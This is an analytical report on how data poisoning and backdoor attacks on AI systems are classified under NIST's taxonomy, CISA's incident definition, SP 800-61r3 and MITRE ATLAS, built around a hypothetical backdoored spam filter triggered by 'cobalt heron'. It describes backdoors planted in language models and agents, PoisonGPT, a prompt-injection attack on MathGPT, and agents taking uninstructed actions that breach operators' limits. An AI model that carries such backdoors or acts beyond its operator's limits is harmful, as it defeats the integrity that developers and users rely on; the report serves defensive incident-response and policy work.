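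On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released an initial public draft of the taxonomy's next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026. Comments are due by December 18, and the 2025 edition is still the latest final one. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. The draft replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". It still classifies attacks by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Anyone who cites an identifier should name the edition until the new version is final.

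### Can the victim find the poison?

Vassilev and colleagues list defences for each class and their limits, which are severe for the attacks that matter most here. A drop in accuracy usually reveals availability poisoning, but developers would rather catch it before training, so many defences try to clean the data. One early method tests each example and excludes it if adding it makes the model less accurate. This method would probably miss the "cobalt heron" emails, which barely affected accuracy.

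Other cleaning methods look for examples that differ from the rest. They work better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. In the 250-document experiments, published seven months after this edition, poison made up a tiny share of the data, which makes that limit look more serious.

Some defences examine the trained model instead. Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. Another approach trains a second model to recognise backdoored ones, but it needs thousands of example models. Most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and researchers have shown that some cleaning methods fail against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

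Defenders also can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. Suppose the company had a client called Cobalt Heron whose genuine invoices often looked like spam. A good filter should learn that the phrase signals legitimate mail, which is also what the attacker wanted it to learn. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to know where the emails came from.

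Targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and full protection against the subpopulation version is provably impossible. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting access to training data and keeping records of its origin. They can also use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, though this often reduces accuracy. A few defences come with mathematical guarantees. One type splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that a small number of poisoned examples can change only a few votes. Vassilev and colleagues call such results encouraging but say the defences need more work before they suit very large models.

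NIST recommends protecting web-scale data with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that a publisher computes from each file and a downloader checks. A hash can reveal that somebody swapped a page after publication, but not that the page was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash. NIST says that filtering a large corpus for poisoned text "may be very difficult". Researchers have also proposed backdoors that would be undetectable even in theory, although nobody had shown them to be practical when the edition came out. The fallback is to treat every model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its output can do.

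Few of these defences offer guarantees, and many past ones failed once researchers attacked them seriously. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating as a security model. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. For poisoning, monitoring pairs naturally with "poison forensics", which traces bad behaviour in a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. Forensics can begin only once somebody has noticed the bad behaviour, which in the spam filter example would be October at the earliest, after the clerk had paid.

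### One backdoor on every dimension

We can fully classify the spam filter attack if we also assume that the attacker knew outsiders could add labelled emails to the company's training set but knew nothing about the model.

| Dimension | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive AI | The filter sorts email into two categories |
| Stage of learning | Training, with a later step at deployment | The attacker plants emails in March; the fraudster sends the trigger in October |
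| Goal | Integrity violation | Chosen spam gets through while other mail is sorted as usual |
| Capabilities | Training data control and testing data control, with no label limit | The attacker writes and labels 50 emails, and the fraudster writes the invoice |
| Knowledge | Black-box | Neither of them needs to know the algorithm or its parameters |
| Identifier | NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning | With labels out of the attacker's hands, it would be NISTAML.021 |

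This table is harder to fill in for a real attack than for an invented one, because the victim might have only 50 strange emails and a missed invoice as evidence. The company would know the system type, but it would have to investigate to find out who set the labels, and it might never learn what the attacker knew. If it found the emails before anyone used the trigger, even the goal could be uncertain, since mislabelled spam might also be a clumsy attempt to degrade the filter or an honest mistake.

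Even when all the facts are known, identifying the attacker's goal can take judgement. A user who gets gibberish from the backdoor in the 250-document experiments has lost the service, which suggests an availability attack, but the index lists backdoors in generative AI only under integrity and privacy. Integrity is the easier fit of the two because the model produces what the attacker wanted.

### No threshold for an incident

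The classification in the table doesn't depend on whether the clerk paid. It would be the same in June, while the backdoor was dormant, or if a researcher had built the filter on a laptop to test the attack.

The glossary's definitions set some minimum conditions. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, so the March planting arguably qualifies before any model has changed. Backdoor poisoning has to make the model behave as the attacker chose in response to the trigger, so the attack meets that definition in April. But the definition sets no rate at which the behaviour must occur. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted fired far more often in their largest model than in their smallest, yet both would get the same identifier. The definitions also don't require that anyone suffers harm or that the victim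 finds out.

The taxonomy also leaves out motive. It defines the attacker's goal as the property they want to violate, and their reasons don't affect the class. Vassilev and colleagues mention free tools that let artists poison their own images to protect their copyright, and warn that malicious people could misuse them. If a developer trained on the images, an artist and a saboteur who used the same tool in the same way would fall into the same class, though a regulator might well want to treat them differently.

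The document uses the word "incident" for Tay, the Gmail spam campaign and the VirusTotal case, but only in its everyday sense, and the glossary doesn't define it. In this edition, NIST also makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, and deliberately leaves out how organisations should decide what to do about the attacks described. NIST is working on incidents separately, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse and malfunction.

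Putting "NISTAML.023" in the training-data field of the OECD's format could still improve a report, because it would at least distinguish an attack from biased or outdated data. But a law that made every case of NISTAML.023 reportable would cover laboratory models that nobody will ever use. It also wouldn't settle whether a company's duty began when the poisoned data was planted, when the model was retrained on it, when the attack was discovered or when it caused a loss. Lawmakers would have to specify which models the law covers and when the duty begins.

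## When is poisoning a cybersecurity incident?

NIST's attack taxonomy sets no threshold for an incident, but the people who respond to cyberattacks need one to know when to act. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released an AI security playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, how that information is protected and what CISA does with it.

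The playbook's working definition of an incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" any of the three security properties of an AI system. The definition also covers threats to those properties in any other system that the AI system enables or creates, or in information stored on any of these systems. Harm to people is not a criterion, and CISA excludes AI safety from the playbook's scope. The poisoning of the spam filter can therefore count as an incident by April, when the company retrains the filter on the planted emails, regardless of the fraudster's invoice in October.

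### Where the definition comes from

Most of the wording in the playbook's definition comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which governs the security of US federal agencies' systems. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to handling incidents (usually cited as SP 800-61r3), uses the Act's definition. The Act applies the same test to "information or an information system". Under the Act, an event also qualifies if it breaks, or is about to break, the law or an organisation's rules on security or acceptable use.

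CISA's version drops that second part, so an employee doesn't cause an AI incident just by breaking a data-handling rule. It also defines an incident in terms of the AI system, which can matter when the training data is stored elsewhere. Suppose the attacker's 50 emails are in an ordinary mail archive that the company copies from whenever it retrains. Under the Act, corrupting the archive is enough, because the archive is information. Under the playbook, someone would have to show that the archive is on the AI system or a connected one, or that the filter itself is in danger. That would be easy for a company that retrains every month but hard for one with no plans to train on the archive.

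The definition is otherwise easy to meet, because to jeopardise something is to put it at risk, and the damage can come later or never. One example from Nelson and colleagues is an attacker who obtains administrator credentials at a software provider, which puts customers' data at risk whether or not the attacker has copied any of it. By the same logic, a backdoor that nobody has triggered already qualifies. "Imminently" extends the definition back a little further, to when the danger is about to arise. Neither version sets a number of days. For poisoned data, the natural reference point is the next training run.

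The words "without lawful authority" exclude most laboratory work, because researchers who poison their own model damage its integrity but have the right to do so.

### NIST's two proposed categories

On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents to prepare new guidance assigned to it in the US government's AI Action Plan. NIST's invitation described an emerging class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". In the opening session, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing incidents into two categories (*AI Incident Management*, 2026).

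They called the first category "AI Under Attack", or AI cybersecurity incidents, and adopted the playbook's definition. Their examples include data poisoning, model theft, prompt injection and the compromise of suppliers' models or datasets. Because the list includes both data poisoning and prompt injection, poisoned training data and poisoned web pages that a chatbot looks up can both belong in this category. The confusion between the two in press reports therefore matters less here than it did for NIST's taxonomy.

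The second category is "AI-Induced Incidents", which Raunak and Cihon describe as "Harm resulting from AI use or failure aside from compromise of security properties". Their examples include help with making a bioweapon, hallucinations, chatbots that encourage a user's delusions, and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend drug doses, and the model recommends a dangerous one that injures a patient. If the model simply made an error, the case is an AI-induced incident. If an attacker poisoned the training data to produce that recommendation, the failure comes from a compromise of the model's integrity, so the words "aside from" exclude it from the second category. It goes under "AI Under Attack" instead, and would even if the model had never been used for a patient. Only the first case counts as harm caused by AI, although the injury is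 the same in both. This classification is exclusive, meaning that each event gets one label.

"Aside from" may also mean only that the compromise isn't itself the harm to be counted, in which case the patient's injury would still count. The slides also describe AI as the "object" of incidents in the first category and the "subject" of those in the second. A poisoned model is the object while the attacker is corrupting it and the subject when it recommends the dose, so we can't classify the case from those labels either.

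Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident, two slides later, omits the phrase. Much like the OECD's definition, it covers any incident in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "caused harm". Under that wording, the poisoned dosing model would fit both categories. The slides don't explain the omission, and they were an outline for discussion, so it would be a mistake to read too much into either version. They also say that the definition could be limited to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. A single false invoice would then probably not count as an AI-induced incident, however the poisoning question is settled.

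Another example on the slides shows how hard it is to assign each event to a single category. Raunak and Cihon list as misuse a threat actor's use of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to make a version without restrictions. That could equally count as a form of model theft, which they list under the first category.

NIST plans two workstreams that follow the same division. One will update cybersecurity incident response practices for attacks on AI. The other will produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. If the exclusion stays, a hospital with a poisoned model would use guidance from the first workstream, which might cover removing the poison in detail but include little on finding the patients who received bad doses.

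### What has followed the workshop

These categories are still working proposals. On November 2, 2026, NIST announced IR 8621, its report on the workshop, which more than 400 people had attended. The announcement describes attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, but does not repeat the words that exclude compromised systems. According to 商傳媒's *NIST揭AI資安應變缺口 監控與鑑識面臨挑戰* (2026), a Taiwanese news account of the report, participants discussed standardising the terms for classifying incidents and recommended a common format for documenting them.

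NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) takes a clearer position on backdoors. It gives voluntary advice to organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or "SI", where older documents have "AI".) It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits or security measures. In a footnote, the agencies count the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, because an adversary directed them, so they do not treat the backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident.

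Hu and colleagues backdoored agents through pretraining, and the agents then ran a command of the attacker's choosing. If such an agent deleted a customer's files, the October definition would exclude the deletion for much the same reason as "aside from compromise" does. The definition might not exclude the result of a cruder attack. If someone scrambled an agent's training data merely to make the agent perform worse, and the agent then made an unauthorised payment, it would be hard to say that the attacker had instructed the payment.

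The agencies accept that one episode can involve both kinds of incident. They describe the AI system as the source of a control incident, and a system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. They note that an agent acting on its own could break into another company's network, in which case the agent would be the source and the network the target. The poisoned dosing model poses a different problem because the attacked system also does the harm.

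### Handling a poisoned model under SP 800-61r3

The first workstream will have to build on the existing guide, SP 800-61, which NIST plans to update. Until then, the April 2025 edition applies. It is for incident response teams in general, and companies can use it voluntarily. Nelson and colleagues organise it around six functions. Three (govern, identify and protect) cover preparation, and the other three (detect, respond and recover) cover the incident itself.

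The guide distinguishes an event, which is anything observable that involves computing equipment, from an adverse event, which has a negative consequence. Only some adverse cybersecurity events are incidents, and it often takes further analysis to tell which. This distinction suits poisoning well because a company can start investigating before it decides what to call the event. For example, an engineer who finds 50 spam emails labelled as legitimate may not know at first whether the cause was sabotage or a tired employee's mistakes.

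*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes three roles AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim or target, which fits the playbook's definition. It can be a deceiver, for example by writing better phishing emails for an attacker, which doesn't. Or it can be a "force-multiplier" that runs an attacker's campaign or helps a defender detect intrusions. Nelson describes these as roles in a particular event, and one system can have more than one. The poisoned spam filter is a victim, but it is also one of the company's defences, so the attack weakens the company's protection against other attacks.

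Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, lists data poisoning among several failures with "no equivalent in traditional IT". He still thinks the usual planning cycle applies, according to the abstract of his talk in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. In his view, responders need to learn about new assets and new kinds of failure, but the discipline is the same.

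1. **Preparation.** Before anything goes wrong, the company lists its models and training data, and records how the filter normally behaves so that it has something to compare against.
2. **Detection.** The backdoor causes no outage and ordinary accuracy hardly moves, so conventional alarms may stay silent. The company probably learns of the problem from the invoice.
3. **Containment.** The company puts an earlier version of the filter back into service. It has to know that the poison arrived in March, or it may restore a version that is already corrupted.
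4. **Recovery.** Machine-learning engineers remove the planted emails, retrain the filter and test it. They know where each model came from, but may never have taken part in an incident response.

Poisoning differs most from a server break-in at the third step. A security team can often disconnect a compromised machine, but the corrupted data may have gone into several models, and each of those may have gone to other teams or customers. In another abstract from the workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that forensic work on AI agents fails if nobody recorded beforehand the conditions needed to reproduce their behaviour. 商傳媒 also mentions that AI systems can give different results under similar conditions, which makes an incident harder to recreate. A language model whose backdoor works on only some attempts is harder to investigate than the spam filter, which would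 give the same answer each time.

The workshop produced another way to classify poisoning. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, runs a channel for developers to exchange security information. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists data poisoning under "vulnerabilities and weaknesses", alongside jailbreaks. This is compatible with NIST's proposal if the weakness is that a model can be poisoned and the incident is that somebody has poisoned one. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor would then count as a weakness. It was relevant to every developer, but it wasn't an occurrence that put any particular company's model at risk.

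### Four routes into the training data

How the poisoned data got into the training set affects all three parts of CISA's definition: what was jeopardised, when the danger became imminent, and whether the person who put it there lacked lawful authority. The table applies the definition to four routes.

| Route | What is jeopardised | When danger to the model is imminent | Is lawful authority lacking? |
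|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters a private dataset | The dataset, then the model | Once the next training run is due to use the data | Yes |
| An insider with valid access alters it | The dataset, then the model | The same | Yes, on the better reading |
| A supplier ships a poisoned dataset | The customer's model, and the supplier's data if an outsider corrupted it | On delivery, if the customer is about to train | Usually |
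| Someone posts poisoned pages for crawlers to collect | The models of whoever trains on the pages | After a developer collects and keeps them | Disputed |

Suppose the spam filter's attacker had broken into the company's storage in March and put the 50 emails there. The attacker had no right to access the storage, and the data lost its integrity as soon as the emails went in. If the attacker could read the other emails, confidentiality was at risk too. Even if the company deleted the planted emails that afternoon, before any retraining, it would still have had an incident under the Act. It would probably also have had one under the playbook, as long as the storage counts as part of the AI system or retraining was about to happen. Under the OECD definition, these events would be a hazard at most.

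An employee whose job is to label training emails can cause a cybersecurity incident by poisoning the dataset, even though they have permission to change it. In the definition, "without lawful authority" applies to "jeopardizes", so the test is whether the employee had authority to put the filter at risk. Permission to label emails doesn't include permission to sabotage the filter, just as a bank clerk who may move customers' money may not move it into their own account. The trainee whom ByteDance dismissed would be a similar case if the allegations were right, although the alleged changes were to code and parameters.

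The 2014 Act makes the insider's case simpler. Sabotage almost certainly breaks a security or acceptable use policy, so it meets the second part of the Act's definition whether or not the insider had authority. Under CISA's narrower wording, the question of authority still has to be settled. If managers approve a backdoor in a test model to see whether their security team can find it, the employee who plants it has authority, and there's no incident. If the test model then reaches customers by mistake, the company can no longer rely on that approval, because nobody approved the model's release.

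Many training pipelines accept contributions from the public, which puts them between an insider's access and the open web. The spam filter attacker in the previous section knew that outsiders could add labelled emails. The company invites every user to press "not spam", but it is asking for honest labels, so a user who submits a false label to corrupt the filter resembles the insider, with weaker obligations. Tay is a harder case, because Microsoft invited people to talk to the chatbot and it isn't obvious which of their remarks went beyond that invitation.

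In one of Nelson and colleagues' examples, an attacker compromises a vendor's software, and customers receive the compromised version. A corrupted dataset can spread in the same way. The supplier has an incident when the attacker corrupts its data, and each customer has one when it is about to train on its copy. If the supplier only sells data and runs no AI system, its incident may be an ordinary cybersecurity incident under the Act and fall outside the playbook's definition, even though its customers' incidents fall within that definition.

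A supplier that poisons its own data doesn't break into any system and can do what it likes with the data, but it has no authority to endanger a customer's model. The customer's agreement to train on the data doesn't give it that authority if the supplier concealed the poison. Disclosure changes this. A security firm might sell poisoned data, clearly labelled, for testing defences. A customer who ignored the label and used the data to train a model meant for real use would have a damaged model, but would struggle to argue that the firm had acted without authority.

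A supplier may also unknowingly gather data from sources that someone else poisoned. Its customers' models are in just as much danger. Whether the poisoner had authority depends on how they got the poison into the data, which will often be by posting it on the web.

**The open web.** Someone writes pages designed to corrupt models, publishes them on their own site and waits for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. This person has not broken into any system, and the developer's crawler has copied the pages accurately.

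Even the first part of the test is hard to apply here, because nobody has modified the page or the developer's copy of it. Only the model changes, and the developer's own training run changes it. The claim that the page jeopardised anything therefore depends on the taxonomy's broad sense of integrity, which includes making a system misperform, not on the U.S. Code's narrower one.

Graf and colleagues estimate that very few planted comments would survive into a training set, so publication alone rarely makes the danger imminent. The danger becomes imminent for a developer only when its crawler has collected enough of the pages, its filters have let them through and a training run is near. Developers will reach that point at different times, if at all, and it may come months after the last page went up.

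The main difficulty is that the definition does not say what the authority has to cover. If it has to cover the act, publishing a lawful page is not an incident, however much damage the page does. If it has to cover the result, the publisher lacks authority, because being free to publish doesn't give anyone a right to change a stranger's model. The insider's case seems to need the second reading. On the web, however, that reading includes far too much. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it would also cover satire, spam and honest mistakes, which can all make a model worse even though the people who publish them have no permission to do so.

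Under an intermediate reading, the answer would depend on whether the person broke a law, a contract or a rule of access. Intruders do, and so do disloyal employees and suppliers who conceal poison. People who publish on their own sites generally don't, unless the content is itself unlawful, but people who use other sites might. Someone who hacks a popular page to plant text has caused an incident for its owner, and automated posting in comment sections often breaks the host's terms of use. Under the Act's second part, breaking those terms could make the posting an incident for the host, although the damaged model belongs to the developer.

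This middle reading handles the four routes most sensibly, but it may exclude poisoning that breaks no law. The Kremlin-linked agency that built thousands of fake sites, for example, may have broken no law where it operates. A developer whose model absorbed the material would need to investigate, roll back and retrain just as after a break-in, yet the poisoning might still not count as an incident. SP 800-61r3 reduces the problem a little, since a response team can investigate an adverse event without first proving who was entitled to do what.

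Artists who use free tools to poison their own images have a better claim to lawful authority than anyone else on this route. They own the images and alter them before anyone copies them, and the poison can affect only developers who take the images. On the middle reading, there is no incident unless the artist breaks a promise, for instance by selling the altered images to a dataset company as clean.

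If authority has to cover the result, the artist is an attacker and the developer a victim, even if the developer copied the images unlawfully. The OECD definition counts breaches of intellectual property rights as harm, so the same training run could also be an AI incident in which the developer harmed the artist. CISA's definition does not mention purpose, which might separate artists from saboteurs, and an investigator often couldn't tell from an altered image what its maker intended. The number of images also matters. One artist's few dozen pictures may be too few to endanger a large image model. If thousands of artists use the same tool, their uploads may together endanger the model even though no single upload does, and "occurrence" would have to cover all of them together.

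## What do MITRE ATLAS case studies record as poisoning?

CISA's definition of an incident depends on whether the attacker had authority, which leaves some poisoning cases in doubt. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a catalogue of how attackers operate, doesn't use that test. It marks each case study as either "Incident", for an attack that took place in the world, or "Exercise", for a demonstration or test. In the July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the 37 lowest-numbered case studies include only two incidents that are mainly about poisoned training data, and neither involved a backdoor.

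### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting into a system (Initial Access) or keeping a foothold there (Persistence). The July release has 16 tactics, ordered roughly from Reconnaissance to Impact. A technique is a way to achieve a tactic's goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A case study describes an attack or test and matches each step to a technique.

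In one case study, Microsoft's own security team attacked an internal cloud service as a test. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, lists the later steps of the attack. The team used a copy of the model to craft misleading inputs offline (White-Box Optimization) and reached the live model through an exposed interface. The team then checked that the inputs worked (Verify Attack) and used them to fool the service (Evade AI Model). This wasn't poisoning, because the team changed the model's inputs but not its training data.

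### The techniques that involve poisoning

MITRE defines Training Data Poisoning as manipulating a model's training or fine-tuning data to influence the model's behaviour. The definition covers adding, removing or changing examples, altering labels, and manipulating feedback or data collection. Several other techniques cover how the poison reaches the victim and how the attacker uses it.

| Technique | Identifier | Tactic | What the attacker does |
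|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 | Persistence | Manipulates the data a model learns from |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | AML.T0115.000 | Resource Development | Releases a poisoned dataset for others to use |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | AML.T0010.002 | Initial Access | Corrupts a dataset or labelling service that the victim relies on |
| Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Changes a model's parameters, directly or through training |
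| Modify AI Model Architecture | AML.T0018.001 | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Adds, removes or replaces parts of the model's structure |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | AI Attack Staging | Puts the trigger into an input |

ATLAS lists Training Data Poisoning under Persistence because the planted behaviour can remain in the model after the poisoned data is gone. The technique covers what NIST divides into availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. An ATLAS label is therefore less specific than a NIST identifier about the poison's effect on the model, but a full ATLAS case study gives more detail about what happened before and after the poisoning.

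MITRE has changed the names and definitions of its techniques over time. An older version of *Poison Training Data* described only a backdoor, in which attackers embed a vulnerability that a trigger activates later. The July wording also covers targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour and poor performance. It fits the Tay chatbot much better, because Tay's users manipulated its feedback and there was no trigger. *Poison Training Data* kept its identifier, but AML.T0019, the identifier for *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, no longer appears among the techniques. Its content is now in AML.T0115.000. Anyone comparing counts from different releases has to allow for such changes.

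Searching ATLAS for "poison" would also return attacks that involve no training. In RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) Poisoning, the attacker plants documents for a chatbot to look up. In AI Agent Tool Poisoning, the attacker tampers with software that an AI agent uses. MITRE lists both separately from Training Data Poisoning.

Models that contain malware can also be confused with poisoned models. Embed Malware and Poison AI Model are both sub-techniques of Manipulate AI Model, but Embed Malware means hiding ordinary malicious code in a model file. The code can run when somebody opens the file, even if the model's parameters are unchanged.

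### One attack, several techniques

The spam filter attack shows how these techniques combine. ATLAS has no case study of it, but the attack's steps fit the July definitions as follows.

| Month | What happens | Technique that fits |
|---|---|---|
| March | The attacker submits 50 mislabelled emails | Training Data Poisoning |
| April | The company retrains the filter on them | Poison AI Model |
| October | A fraudster puts "cobalt heron" in a false invoice | Insert Backdoor Trigger |
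| October | The filter lets the invoice through | Evade AI Model |
| October | A clerk pays it | External Harms: Financial Harm |

The April step doesn't fit ATLAS neatly, because ATLAS techniques are actions an adversary takes and here the victim does the training. A case study could reasonably leave the step out and treat the changed filter as the result of the March step.

The last row, External Harms, matters more for classification. MITRE lists it as a technique under Impact, with sub-techniques for financial, reputational, societal and user harm and for intellectual property theft. ATLAS can therefore record that people lost money or were harmed in other ways, but only as one possible step in an attack. If the clerk had refused to pay, the table would have the same first four rows and no fifth.

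Insert Backdoor Trigger also has a gap, because MITRE lists it only for predictive AI, such as a spam filter, and researchers have repeatedly planted triggers in language models. The 250-document experiments used a trigger much as the fraudster does here, but on language models.

### VirusTotal, split-view and PoisonGPT

ATLAS marks the VirusTotal case as an Incident. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware used to lock a victim's files and demand payment. They found that somebody had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had been compiled at the same moment. The researchers concluded that the person had used "metame", a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants didn't run but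 were still classified as ransomware.

In ATLAS terms, obtaining metame fits Obtain Capabilities, and uploading the variants fits AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data, because security companies rely on shared samples. If detectors then learned from the variants, that was Training Data Poisoning. MITRE's summary leaves some doubt about whether they did, since a detector might have labelled a broken variant as ransomware because it looked like the original, without any retraining. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown. The person may have wanted to weaken malware detectors, or may only have been trying out the tool.

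ATLAS marks the split-view attack as an exercise. The attack targets datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, where a page may change between the time the list is compiled and the time a developer downloads the data. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and other organisations looked for listed addresses on expired domains that were for sale. For ten popular datasets, they found that an attacker could buy enough of these domains to carry out a poisoning attack.

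An attacker who replaced the content on these domains would not need to break into a developer's systems or even know who the developers are. But the result concerns what an attacker could do, and MITRE's summary includes no example of a model trained on swapped pages. PromptRiskDB still lists the case under Poison Training Data, the technique's older name. A search for cases under a technique can therefore return both attacks that happened and studies showing that an attack is possible.

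PoisonGPT was also an exercise. In July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered an already trained open-source language model so that it would state a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. They edited the model's parameters directly, which NIST's taxonomy classes as model poisoning, not training-data poisoning. The main ATLAS techniques that fit are Poison AI Model and Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models. If a company had downloaded the model and built a product on it, AI Supply Chain Compromise would apply too.

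The upload made PoisonGPT available outside the laboratory. MITRE lists Hugging Face's users as the target and notes that they could have downloaded the model and spread its misinformation. MITRE describes the harms as potential, and its summary doesn't mention anyone who relied on the false fact.

### What "incident" means in ATLAS

MITRE marks 11 of the case studies numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0036 as incidents and the other 26 as exercises. For ten of the 11 incidents, it lists an attacker, sometimes as "Unknown", and separately names whoever reported the attack. It lists no reporter for any of the exercises, presumably because the people who ran the test also published it.

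The exception is a 2020 case about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. An outside researcher found that a security lapse let anyone register an account on the company's private code repository, which held passwords and keys to stored video. MITRE marks the case as an incident and lists the researcher's security firm as the actor. It warns in its summary that someone with access to the training data could make the model misclassify people, but doesn't report that anyone did.

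MITRE also marks a 2023 attack on a public website as an exercise, although the text of the case study uses the word "incident" for it. The website, MathGPT, used a language model to answer maths questions. A man tricked it into running his code, obtained its key for the paid AI service behind it, and carried out a denial-of-service attack. He told the site's operators what he had found, which may be why MITRE treats the case as a test.

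ATLAS can mark a case as an Incident even if the attack fails. In one case from December 2022, phishing websites used altered brand logos to try to get past a commercial detector. The logos fooled one component, but others flagged the sites. In another case, a man wearing wigs got past an identity-checking service and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. ATLAS marks both cases as incidents, though only the second describes any loss.

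An ATLAS incident is therefore closer to a security incident than to an AI incident as the OECD defines it. If the company had discovered the backdoor in its spam filter in June, before the fraud, ATLAS could have recorded the case as an incident, because somebody had actually attacked the filter. Under the OECD definition, it would probably have been a hazard. If the company's own security team had planted the emails as a test, ATLAS would have recorded it as an exercise.

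However, the Exercise mark doesn't show that the people affected had agreed to the test. Nothing in the PoisonGPT summary suggests that Hugging Face's users had. Some ATLAS exercises might therefore meet CISA's definition of an incident, which depends on lawful authority and makes no exception for research. A regulator who used the ATLAS marks to decide which events companies must report would miss any that do.

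### How many cases concern poisoning?

Judging by MITRE's summaries, five of those 37 case studies are mainly about poisoning or backdoors.

| Case study | Mark | What the attacker or researcher targeted |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal Poisoning | Incident | Shared malware samples |
| Tay Poisoning | Incident | Conversations that a chatbot learned from |
| Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps | Exercise | The structure of finished models |
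| PoisonGPT | Exercise | The parameters of a finished model |
| Web-Scale Data Poisoning: Split-View Attack | Exercise | Web pages listed in public datasets |

Of the five case studies, only VirusTotal, Tay and the split-view attack concern training data. The mobile app study, the only one whose summary describes a backdoor, involved adding a malicious component to models already inside apps. The researchers identified 54 vulnerable apps, including some for recognising banknotes and faces.

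A looser count would include cases, such as Clearview AI, in which somebody could have poisoned a model but apparently didn't. In another such case, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet, which together held over 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the stores let outsiders change their contents. MITRE calls the case "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack" and marks it as an exercise, but the summary describes only an opportunity to tamper.

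These figures do not cover all of ATLAS, which has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 33 case studies in the version released in autumn 2025, and EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, reports a more recent total of 57. EC-Council calls them "real-world case studies", which is misleading because at least 26 are exercises. Counting cases by technique could also give a different result from counting them by summary, because poisoning may be a minor step in a case about something else.

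The number of incidents is weak evidence of how often poisoning happens, because ATLAS includes only attacks that somebody noticed and described publicly. Tay's behaviour was obvious, and the VirusTotal samples arrived in a conspicuous burst. The owner of a model with a dormant backdoor might notice nothing, so the absence of a backdoor among the 11 incidents doesn't show that attackers haven't planted any.

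### What the maturity ratings add

ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. MITRE added these ratings to its data in autumn 2025. The lowest, Feasible, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means that it has been shown in realistic tests, and Realized means that attackers have used it in real attacks. MITRE (2026) has since added a Technique Maturity filter to the ATLAS website, so defenders can separate emerging threats from established ones without reading the data file.

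MITRE rates Training Data Poisoning as Realized, but it rates Poison AI Model, Insert Backdoor Trigger and the publication of poisoned datasets as only Demonstrated. These ratings suggest that attackers have corrupted training data outside laboratories, while the evidence for trigger-activated backdoors still comes from tests.

The ratings are not entirely consistent. Poison AI Model includes training a model on poisoned data, so it should also be rated Realized, because Tay's users changed a model this way in a real attack. Publishing poisoned models is rated Realized, but its definition includes models that carry malicious code. One ATLAS incident involves models on Hugging Face that gave attackers control of a victim's computer when loaded. That incident would justify the rating even if nobody had published a model with poisoned parameters outside a test.

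A rating also doesn't show how often or how recently attackers have used a technique. Tay dates from 2016 and learned directly from strangers' messages, so it is poor evidence about a language model trained on filtered web pages. A bank deciding how much to spend on checking its training data would learn more from the case studies behind the rating.

### AI Incident Sharing

Many companies would rather not publicly disclose attacks on their own models. In October 2024 MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, a voluntary scheme that lets organisations report attacks and accidents involving AI systems in confidence. Trusted members receive the reports with identifying details removed. Because the scheme covers accidents, it is broader than ATLAS, which is about adversaries.

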